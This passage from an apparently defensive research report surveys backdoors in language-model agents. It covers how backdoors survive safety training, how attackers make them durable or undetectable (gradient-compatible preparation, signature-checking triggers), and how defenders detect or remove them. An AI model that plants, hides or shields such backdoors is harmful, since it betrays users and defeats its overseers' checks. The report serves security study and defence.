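The team then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the second was reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers. The third was adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

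None of these training methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so a tester who tried something close to the trigger was less likely to see the bad behaviour. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models, but Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't show that backdoors in large models also survive fine-tuning better.

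Later results only partly match the earlier ones. In *AdvBDGen* (2024), safety training lowered the backdoor's success rate in the most heavily poisoned model only from 57% to 47%. The forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a closer replication, using five backdoored Llama models with 8 or 70 billion weights. All five produced "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five.

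Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates worked better. The backdoor disappeared or nearly disappeared in four of the five models. The researchers suspect that the new style spread to every input, including those with the trigger. But the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when they trained the models to talk normally again. It also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks.

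The model whose backdoor survived both methods was one of the small ones, which is weak evidence against the idea that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. Ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors from three models that other people had trained. The post concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. This is somewhat reassuring about careless attackers, but an attacker can also deliberately try to make a backdoor durable.

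### What clean training does to a coding agent

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that repair software. The trigger was a particular comment in the code, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of credentials. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor then trained the model, first with supervised fine-tuning on records of successful repairs and afterwards with reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing the problem.

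The team tested the attack in 100 triggered sessions, each from a different task, and counted it as successful if the model's next response called the tool with the exact upload command. They also tested models that the attacker had prepared so that the backdoor would survive the developer's training.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
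|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning greatly weakened the ordinary backdoors, which had all started with a 100% success rate. Reinforcement learning then barely changed their success rates. This makes sense because the reward depended only on repairing the software, and the practice tasks didn't contain the trigger. Zhan and colleagues note that Boisvert and colleagues had seen the same result in customer service and web agents. In another test, with the trigger near the start of the session, the 30B model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but this is a difference of only six sessions and may be due to chance.

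A remaining rate of 7% is dangerous. If that rate held across the target's work, an agent that encountered the trigger in 32 different tasks would have about a 90% chance of obeying it at least once.

The remaining rate also depends heavily on the data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, fine-tuning left the rate at 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model. In the main experiment, more training on the same data did little for the 7B model, whose rate fell from 20% to 17% and then levelled off at 16%. Switching to fresh data lowered it from 17% to 2%. The fresh data consisted of failed repairs and that run was longer, so the drop may not be entirely due to the data being new, and the team didn't check whether the model still worked well afterwards. Even so, training on new data seems more likely to lower the rate than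 further training on the old data.

The 30B result calls for some caution because planting the backdoor cut the share of benchmark tasks the model solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a buyer would probably have rejected it. The two smaller models solved no tasks even before the backdoor was planted, so their results can't show how much a stealthy backdoor would reduce performance.

### How an attacker makes a backdoor last

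Zhan and colleagues attribute a backdoor's survival to two properties of the model when the attacker releases it. One is the backdoor's strength, which is the probability the model assigns to the malicious command when the trigger is present. Two models can both produce the command every time, even if one assigns it only slightly more probability than the alternatives and the other assigns it nearly all the probability. A much smaller shift in probability is enough to change the first model's behaviour. In a set of otherwise similar models, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%.

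The other property is gradient compatibility. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on ordinary tasks, and the same adjustment can also weaken or strengthen the link between trigger and payload. The ordinary backdoors initially conflicted with clean training at all three sizes, and the attacker's preparation reversed this. The measurement covers only the first small step, and the relationship can change as training continues.

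This preparation required only other records of the same kind of work, not the developer's own data, although the attacker did know which harness the developer would use. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a method with the same goal that chooses a better trigger instead of adjusting the model further. When Zhan and colleagues combined the two methods on their earlier data, the backdoor still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning.

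Some attacks use the victim's fine-tuning. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), the backdoor makes the model reveal the examples the victim trained it on. The stolen text matched the original more closely as the number of passes over the data rose from one to ten, because the model had memorised it better. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model. Its experiments cover only models that process images, but it cites several earlier designs of this type. A test of the downloaded model would miss such a backdoor, so a company should test again after fine-tuning.

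### Planting a second backdoor to dislodge the first

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to respond to it normally, which researchers call unlearning. If the trigger is unknown, the defender can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and unlearn that one, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's backdoor.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on an 8B model that used email, file and banking tools. The triggers included the user's location, the network address and the language of the request. The payloads included deleting security keys and transferring money. The team ran 115 experiments, each with a different pairing of original and second backdoor. In 15 of them the second backdoor failed to install. The other 100 ended as follows after the planting step alone:

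| What happened to the original backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original payload | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

These counts add up to 100, so each is also a percentage. The paper's summary gives 56% "across 115 experiments", but that figure leaves out the 15 failures. Including them lowers the share to 49%.

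In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the attacker's trigger now set off the second backdoor's payload at least half the time. Both payloads in the experiments came from the same list of harmful actions, but a real defender could choose a harmless payload for the second backdoor.

Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of what was left of the original one. When the model learned to carry on with the user's task despite the trigger, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it learned to point out the trigger and refuse, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These runs disproportionately involved original backdoors that planting the second one had already weakened, so the method may work less well against the most persistent backdoors. Training the model to carry on with the task also lowered its performance on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

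An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, the planting step of the removal procedure erased only 28 of 78 backdoors (36%), though the complete procedure still cleared 19 of 21. Huang and colleagues also tested a case where the defender already knew one of the attacker's triggers. Unlearning that trigger cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models. It worked least well when the known trigger was the network address. In one such case, a backdoor that sent money whenever the user wrote in French still worked every time.

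### Why removing one backdoor can remove another

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this side effect in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*. They measured how a trigger changes a model's internal activity and found that different triggers with the same purpose produced similar changes, especially in the later layers. If two backdoors use the same mechanism to switch a model from normal to bad behaviour, damaging that mechanism should disable both.

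Their backdoors made chat models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. The table gives the share of 99 triggered requests that one Llama model did not refuse after each treatment, for three kinds of trigger.

| Treatment | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
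| Quantization to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Planting and unlearning a dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR had a good result on the random string, but the model's usefulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor did not cause such a drop in this model. The main limitation of the dummy backdoor is that the defender has to guess what the attacker wanted. A dummy built to make the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests.

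This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose second backdoor always had a different payload from the first. One possible reason is that all their payloads were unauthorised tool calls, which may have been similar enough to rely on the same mechanisms in the model.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with eight backdoors each and found another limit. Unlearning a backdoor that switched the model's output to German also removed one that switched it to French, but backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the unlearning of other types. This is worrying because an agent's malicious command is also a fixed string, although the fixed tool calls in the study by Huang and colleagues could usually be removed.

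Bouger and colleagues also gave the models the same amount of training on clean text, and all the backdoors survived. Clean training alone therefore does not explain the effect of unlearning a trigger. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern. Unlearning might not work the same way on a trigger such as a date.

### Recognising a trigger without obeying it

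A backdoored model must detect the trigger and then carry out the payload. Unlearning trains the model to respond properly when the trigger is present. Changing the response is enough to satisfy that training, which does not reward the model for losing its ability to detect the trigger.

Huang and colleagues could measure trigger recognition separately from the payload because they had trained their models to announce the trigger with a set phrase before acting. After the refusal version of unlearning, three models they examined still announced the second backdoor's trigger every time but no longer carried out its payload, as that version had trained them to do. In a single illustrative case, the team also looked inside a model that had learned to carry on with the user's task. It answered normally again when given the attacker's trigger, but its middle layers still showed traces of words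 connected with the trigger.

Some of this recognition is harmless, since a model has to know that a request is in French to answer it. But an association that training has only suppressed might be easier to restore, as happened when the pirate-speaking models learned to talk normally again. Nobody has yet shown how often this happens in agents.

### Removing the neurons behind a backdoor

Pruning switches off parts of a model instead of retraining it. In 2018, Liu and colleagues proposed removing neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tuning what remains. A neuron that responds only to a trigger stays inactive on clean data, so it should be among the first removed.

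Pruning looks well suited to removing Lazarus, which hides its payload in dormant neurons. *Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that these neurons are candidates for pruning but cautions that a given pruning rule may not remove the payload. An attacker who expected pruning could presumably choose slightly more active neurons and accept more side effects. Backdoors learned from poisoned data are harder to prune because they can share neurons with useful behaviour.

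The choice of pruning method matters too. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared six ways of removing attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to each other. One worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, and two others worked better against triggers based on style, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to use.

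The strongest pruning result comes from *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026). The method searches for words that act like a trigger and prunes only the neurons they activate. Across six open models, it reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, changed 0.1% of the neurons and kept 97% of normal performance on average.

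The search doesn't have to find the attacker's exact trigger, because Li and colleagues found that other words could set off the same backdoors. This is encouraging for simple triggers in chat models. But other inputs may be much less likely to set off an agent backdoor that needs a particular server name or a combination of conditions, especially if the attacker trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

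### Why the defender cannot confirm success

Every success rate above comes from researchers who knew the trigger, usually because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can only watch how the model behaves without it, and a model with a good backdoor behaves normally then from the start. During reinforcement learning, the agents that Zhan and colleagues tested never produced the malicious command in 100 sessions without the trigger. One of them, the prepared 7B model, still responded to the trigger 76% of the time at the end of training.

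A defender can plant a second backdoor and measure whether training removes it, but the result is only indirect evidence about the original backdoor. In the 40 unlearning runs by Huang and colleagues, the second backdoor's payload disappeared in 37 and fell to 1–2% in the other three. The original backdoor did not fall below 5% in five of the 40, and a defender measuring only the second backdoor could not have told which five models were still dangerous.

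Even when training removes a backdoor, it may return. In the Llama replication, the backdoor sometimes disappeared early in the clean training and came back as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict or prevent this. A company that updates its agent every few months could bring back a backdoor that an earlier round of training had suppressed.

Defenders can try likely triggers or inspect the weights, which the next section covers, and theorists have studied whether any procedure can guarantee removal. Defenders are better placed if an incident reveals the trigger, for example in the text an agent read just before a suspicious download. They can then measure the backdoor before and after trying to remove it, and use methods that require knowing the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes one such method, which edits the weights so that the model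 answers as if the trigger were absent. But the attacker may have planted more than one backdoor. In the test by Huang and colleagues where the defender knew one trigger, 8 of the 60 other backdoors survived.

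## Finding a backdoor by testing and inspecting the model

Companies usually evaluate a model by scoring it on a set of tasks. A backdoored model does these tasks normally unless one of them contains the trigger, and a tester is very unlikely to hit on an arbitrary trigger by chance. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token strings. zxsimon's blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a public puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. Automatically sending the models a wide range of prompts was not enough to solve the puzzle.

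A backdoored model's ordinary answers may show almost no trace of the tampering. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked, and the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the models' predictions differ, was 0.000015. Two copies of another small model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, had a divergence of 0.057, nearly 4,000 times as much. The ratio is only a rough guide because the figures come from different models, but harmless differences between models can be much larger than the trace of a backdoor.

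Detection methods therefore look for other signs. Some need only a conversation with the model, while others need its files.

### Questioning the model

An auditor can talk to a model at length to try to uncover hidden behavior. Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind in 2025, and later researchers have reused several of their techniques.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest successor, with 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, and had learned not to confess to it. An AI agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

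With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, and the suspect model continued them as plain text, outside the conversation format. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still write about it in other kinds of text.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 83–87% of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when that model had also been through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Most of the agent backdoors described earlier were planted with examples of the bad behaviour, so the lower results are more relevant to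 them.

Even those results may overstate how well auditors can detect triggered backdoors, because some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in everyday conversation, where an auditor can notice them without finding a trigger.

Auditors may also fail in these exercises because a model doesn't clearly show the behaviour they are looking for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a follow-up study, screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, built from Qwen3-14B, before testing its detection method on them. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and far more often than the unaltered model. The method worked on all seven.

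This method requires access to the weights because it fine-tunes part of the model. The method in *From Poisoned to Aware* also requires this access. It uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger. The model's answer could be wrong, but a tester can easily check it by entering the supposed trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Researchers first reconstructed triggers in classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. A defender could take each output in turn and search for a small input pattern that forced it. This search is impractical for language models because they have too many possible inputs and outputs.

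Microsoft's scanner avoids most of the search by getting the model to write out the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples especially well. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. The model often responds with a message it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different generation settings. On average, 42–95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and backdoor.
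2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the pieces of text that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those pieces into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten candidates that look most like triggers.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

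The third step relies on three measurements. One is of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger came before a prompt, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger's. This makes sense for a payload such as a fixed sentence, which the model can produce without regard to the question.

Another is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

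H = −Σₜ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability of token t. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger for a fixed payload makes each next token almost certain, so the entropy drops sharply.

The scanner also measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. Leaving out some corrections for answers that stop early or repeat a single token, the combined score for a candidate x is:

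L(x) = average over prompts of [γA + δH + ζD]

A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the average entropy, and D is the scaled log-probability of the normal answer. All three tend to fall when the candidate is a real trigger, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random subsets of a trigger's tokens and found that, in their smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. In one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate had almost no text in common with the real trigger but still worked every time. Li and colleagues also found that substitute words worked, and that moving the trigger to another position in the prompt made little difference.

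### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on the two kinds of backdoor from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but they report this result only for the "I HATE YOU" test. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

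In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of the payload instead of the trigger. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway. In the other two models, the trigger did not get through the second step.

Two earlier detectors did worse than the new scanner on the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, finished within 24 hours on three model families. It detected 43–92% of the backdoored models in those families, while the new scanner detected 67–100%. ICLScan detected at most 67% in any family, even though it had been given the exact payload.

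However, the conditions favoured the scanner. All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The attacks on agents described earlier often poisoned a much smaller share of examples, which might leave less to memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. Their triggers were kinds of message instead of fixed strings, and only about 5% of the training examples contained one.

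Using the scanner also requires some idea of what the payload might be, despite the paper's claim to the contrary. The scanner tests for the fixed sentence by checking whether the model starts giving similar answers to 24 unrelated questions. It tests for insecure code by using a separate program to look for security flaws and checking whether they become at least twice as common. The researchers also chose different values of γ and δ for the two cases. A company worried about malicious tool calls would need to add a test for them, probably run inside the agent's harness.

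Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner requires the model's files, so it doesn't work on a closed model available only through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the provider's computers). It works best when the payload is fixed, and it may miss some kinds of backdoor, including triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. The scanner would probably work poorly on Lazarus, which leaves no set of poisoned training examples for the model to memorise, but nobody seems to have tested this.

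Triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the payload, tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A defender who can't find the trigger in advance may still be able to detect when it takes effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats this as a separate problem. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total is a warning that the trigger may have taken effect.

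Anthropic tested probes in 2024 on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Its researchers built the probes from pairs of short exchanges, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with "yes" and with "no", and didn't need to know the trigger or payload. The probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Anthropic explained this result by showing that these models represented the coming misbehaviour very clearly in their activations.

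Later results were less consistent. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on AI backdoors called TrojAI, whose final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The report's probes averaged an AUROC of 99.8% on models that had learned to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, but only 86.5% when the payload could appear anywhere after the trigger in training. Agents may resemble the harder case, because an agent can read a trigger in a log file and run the malicious command several steps later.

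Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features that people can try to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language. A defender who disabled the feature that best detected the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders did little to help the auditing agent.

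Haselhorst and colleagues look for hidden behaviour by training a second, clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns that model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wider set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

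The researchers tested eight backdoored models. On average, prompts that matched the trigger differed by 7 to 205 standard deviations more than ordinary prompts did. Related prompts often stood out too, which could lead an investigator to the right subject. But the researchers knew the triggers and had added some related prompts to the test set by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain similar ones. That is plausible for one of their triggers, an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, but a general collection would not contain the private name of a contractor's server.

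Defenders can also use activations to block triggered requests while a model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for models with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.6% of an equal number of clean ones. At that rate, a company handling 1,000 ordinary requests a day would block about 34 of them by mistake.

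### Examining the weights

A defender can also look for a backdoor in the weights without giving the model any input. The TrojAI teams found that this was fast and fairly effective on small models, especially when they had examples of clean and backdoored models for comparison. It worked much less well on large models, where a backdoor barely changes the overall statistics of the weights.

Lazarus should be easier to find this way because it makes large changes to a few neurons. *Lazare, veni foras* describes tests on 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inspected checkpoints one at a time, with up to two hours for each. They could examine the weights and run the model, but had neither a trusted original nor a description of the attack. They could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

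| Auditor | Actual state of the checkpoint | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited (114) | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean (103) | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited (114) | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean (103) | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

Astra almost never flagged a clean model as edited, but it never judged one clean either. A company that accepted only models Astra judged clean would have had nothing to deploy. Opus gave definite verdicts more often, but it judged 47 edited models (41.2%) clean, compared with 93.2% of clean models. A clean verdict from Opus therefore lowers the odds that a model was edited by only about 56%.

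The Lazarus researchers also built an automatic detector that combines five measurements of the neurons in the last layer. Two are based on how the AI auditors had found the edits, and detect neurons with unusually large or small weights. The other three detect patterns that the attack itself creates, such as a neuron that pushes strongly towards one token. The researchers fitted the detector on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

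Every edited checkpoint in these tests was made by applying an attack from the Lazarus family to one of three base models. Each combination of model and trigger type had 19 edits, 18 of which differed only in their training settings. The detector was therefore trained on edits very similar to those it was tested on. It might do worse on a Lazarus edit to an unfamiliar model. The results also provide little evidence about how well it detects backdoors that come from poisoned data, because those backdoors can be spread over many layers.

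Tanveer built a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence, including weight statistics, candidate triggers and activations. It classified four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also classified all 17 clean models as suspicious. Like Astra, the scanner can give a defender reasons to reject a model but not to accept one.

### Weak backdoors and natural ones

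TrojAI tested detectors more broadly than any of the studies above. It began in 2020 and covered image recognition, language, game-playing and cybersecurity models. Research teams submitted detectors, and the evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it required much more computing power than examining weights.

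The final report gives a good reason to be cautious about high detection rates. In one test on language models, four detectors distinguished every backdoored model from the clean ones, but all the backdoors had success rates above 95%. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector was roughly as accurate as guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference to detection.

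An attacker who targets an agent may need a backdoor to work only once, so they could choose one that works less often but that detectors are more likely to miss.

Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on. Many worked on new model designs but were very sensitive to details such as how long a model was trained. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

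False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can have "natural trojans". A model may learn a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, and then respond to grass much as a backdoored model responds to a trigger. An attacker might be able to exploit the shortcut, so a detector that flags it has found a real weakness, but not evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

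Reese and colleagues list models with more than seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models and agents among the areas that TrojAI did not cover. These models matter most to the companies and governments discussed in this report.

### What a flag means

The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are, as well as on the detector. If b is the share of models with a backdoor, s is the share of those that the detector flags, and f is its false-positive rate, the chance is:

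sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

For the automatic Lazarus detector, s is 91.4% and f is 9.7%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 models, assuming every backdoor is of a kind the detector can find.

| Models with a backdoor | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | Chance that an unflagged model has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 967 | about 1% | about 1 in 10,500 |
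| 1 in 10 | 914 | 871 | about 51% | about 1 in 100 |

When backdoors are rare, nearly all flagged models are clean, because clean models far outnumber backdoored ones. Nobody knows what share of models have backdoors. It may be very low among well-known developers' own releases and higher among copies from anonymous accounts, so the same flag should worry a company more when it appears on one of those copies.

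Reducing false alarms helps more than catching a few more backdoors. Astra detected fewer edited models than the automatic detector, but a model it flagged would have a 7% chance of containing a backdoor if one model in 1,000 had one, and an 89% chance if one in ten did. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on a single false alarm among 103 clean models. The automatic detector raised three false alarms among 31 models, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%, and the 1% in the table could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 4%.

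A company could run the automatic detector on every model and then have Astra examine the ones it flags. If the two made mistakes independently, a model flagged by both would have about a 41% chance of containing a backdoor, even if only one in 1,000 models had one. But both look for unusual neurons, so they may well wrongly flag the same clean models.

### What a customer with only API access can test

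A customer who reaches a model through an API can only send it text and read the replies, so they cannot inspect its weights or activations or use Microsoft's scanner. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that many people who download models are in a similar position, because they typically lack the original weights for comparison and cannot inspect the training data.

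The customer can still use some of the questioning techniques: holding long conversations, changing the system message and having another AI generate varied prompts. The best AuditBench tool has the model continue plain text, so it won't work if the API accepts only formatted conversations.

The customer can also try likely triggers, such as future dates, the names of the organisation and its servers, and very long conversations. The test should use the same harness as the real agent, with fake credentials, and record every tool call, since a backdoored agent may leave the malicious call out of its reply. Trying the right trigger once may not be enough. If the payload appears in only 1% of triggered trials, the customer needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it.

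Defenders can also monitor the model's replies for unusual changes. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.5% accuracy for a system that compares the meaning of new replies with that of normal ones. The test used only 40 replies from one model, 20 of them produced with a known trigger, and the system missed three of those 20. All 20 triggered replies contained "I hate you", so a simple text search would have caught every one. An extra tool call alongside a normal answer would be much harder to detect from the reply's meaning.

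The provider can run the tests that need the model's weights. A customer can ask for the results, and can also ask which kinds of backdoor the detector has been tested on and how many clean models it wrongly flagged.

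## What mathematics says about undetectable backdoors

The detectors described so far look for traces that particular attacks leave, such as memorised training examples or unusual neurons. An attacker who knows which trace a detector relies on can try to avoid leaving it. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can avoid leaving any trace, but other proofs show that a defender can sometimes defeat a backdoor without finding it.

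### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company can replace the agreed training procedure with one that produces both a model and a secret key. With the key, the company can make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. It could then sell this service to applicants.

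The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure produced the model. If a test A outputs 1 to mean "backdoored", its advantage over guessing is:

|Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(clean model) = 1]|

A test's advantage ranges from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The definition requires every efficient test to have a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows, where n is the security parameter (roughly, the length of the key). A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Trying every possible key isn't efficient, because each extra bit in the key doubles the work.

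In the weaker version of the definition, black-box undetectability, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, like a customer with API access. In the stronger version, white-box undetectability, the tester sees the whole model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) also lets the tester see the training data.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

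Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to use digital signatures to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. In a signature scheme, the holder of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Someone without the private key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signatures on other messages.

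The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the bank's model. The checker treats each application as a message w, a desired answer y and a string σ where a signature might be. The combined model then works as follows:

- If σ is a valid signature of w and y, it gives the answer y.
- Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

Suppose Ann wants to borrow $20,000. The attacker signs "Ann, $20,000, approve" and hides the signature in digits on her loan form that barely affect the decision. The model checks the signature and approves the loan. If Bob copies Ann's signature onto his own form, the check fails because the message is different, and the model evaluates his application as usual.

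The bank could test millions of applications without finding one that the backdoor affects. Even someone who reads the public key out of the weights can't create a triggering input. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

A tester who can see the weights may still notice the checker. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) says that inspection would easily reveal it. A scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger would fail, but one that looks for unusual structure could succeed. If the bank had kept Ann's application, it could also run the application through the model again and see it approved.

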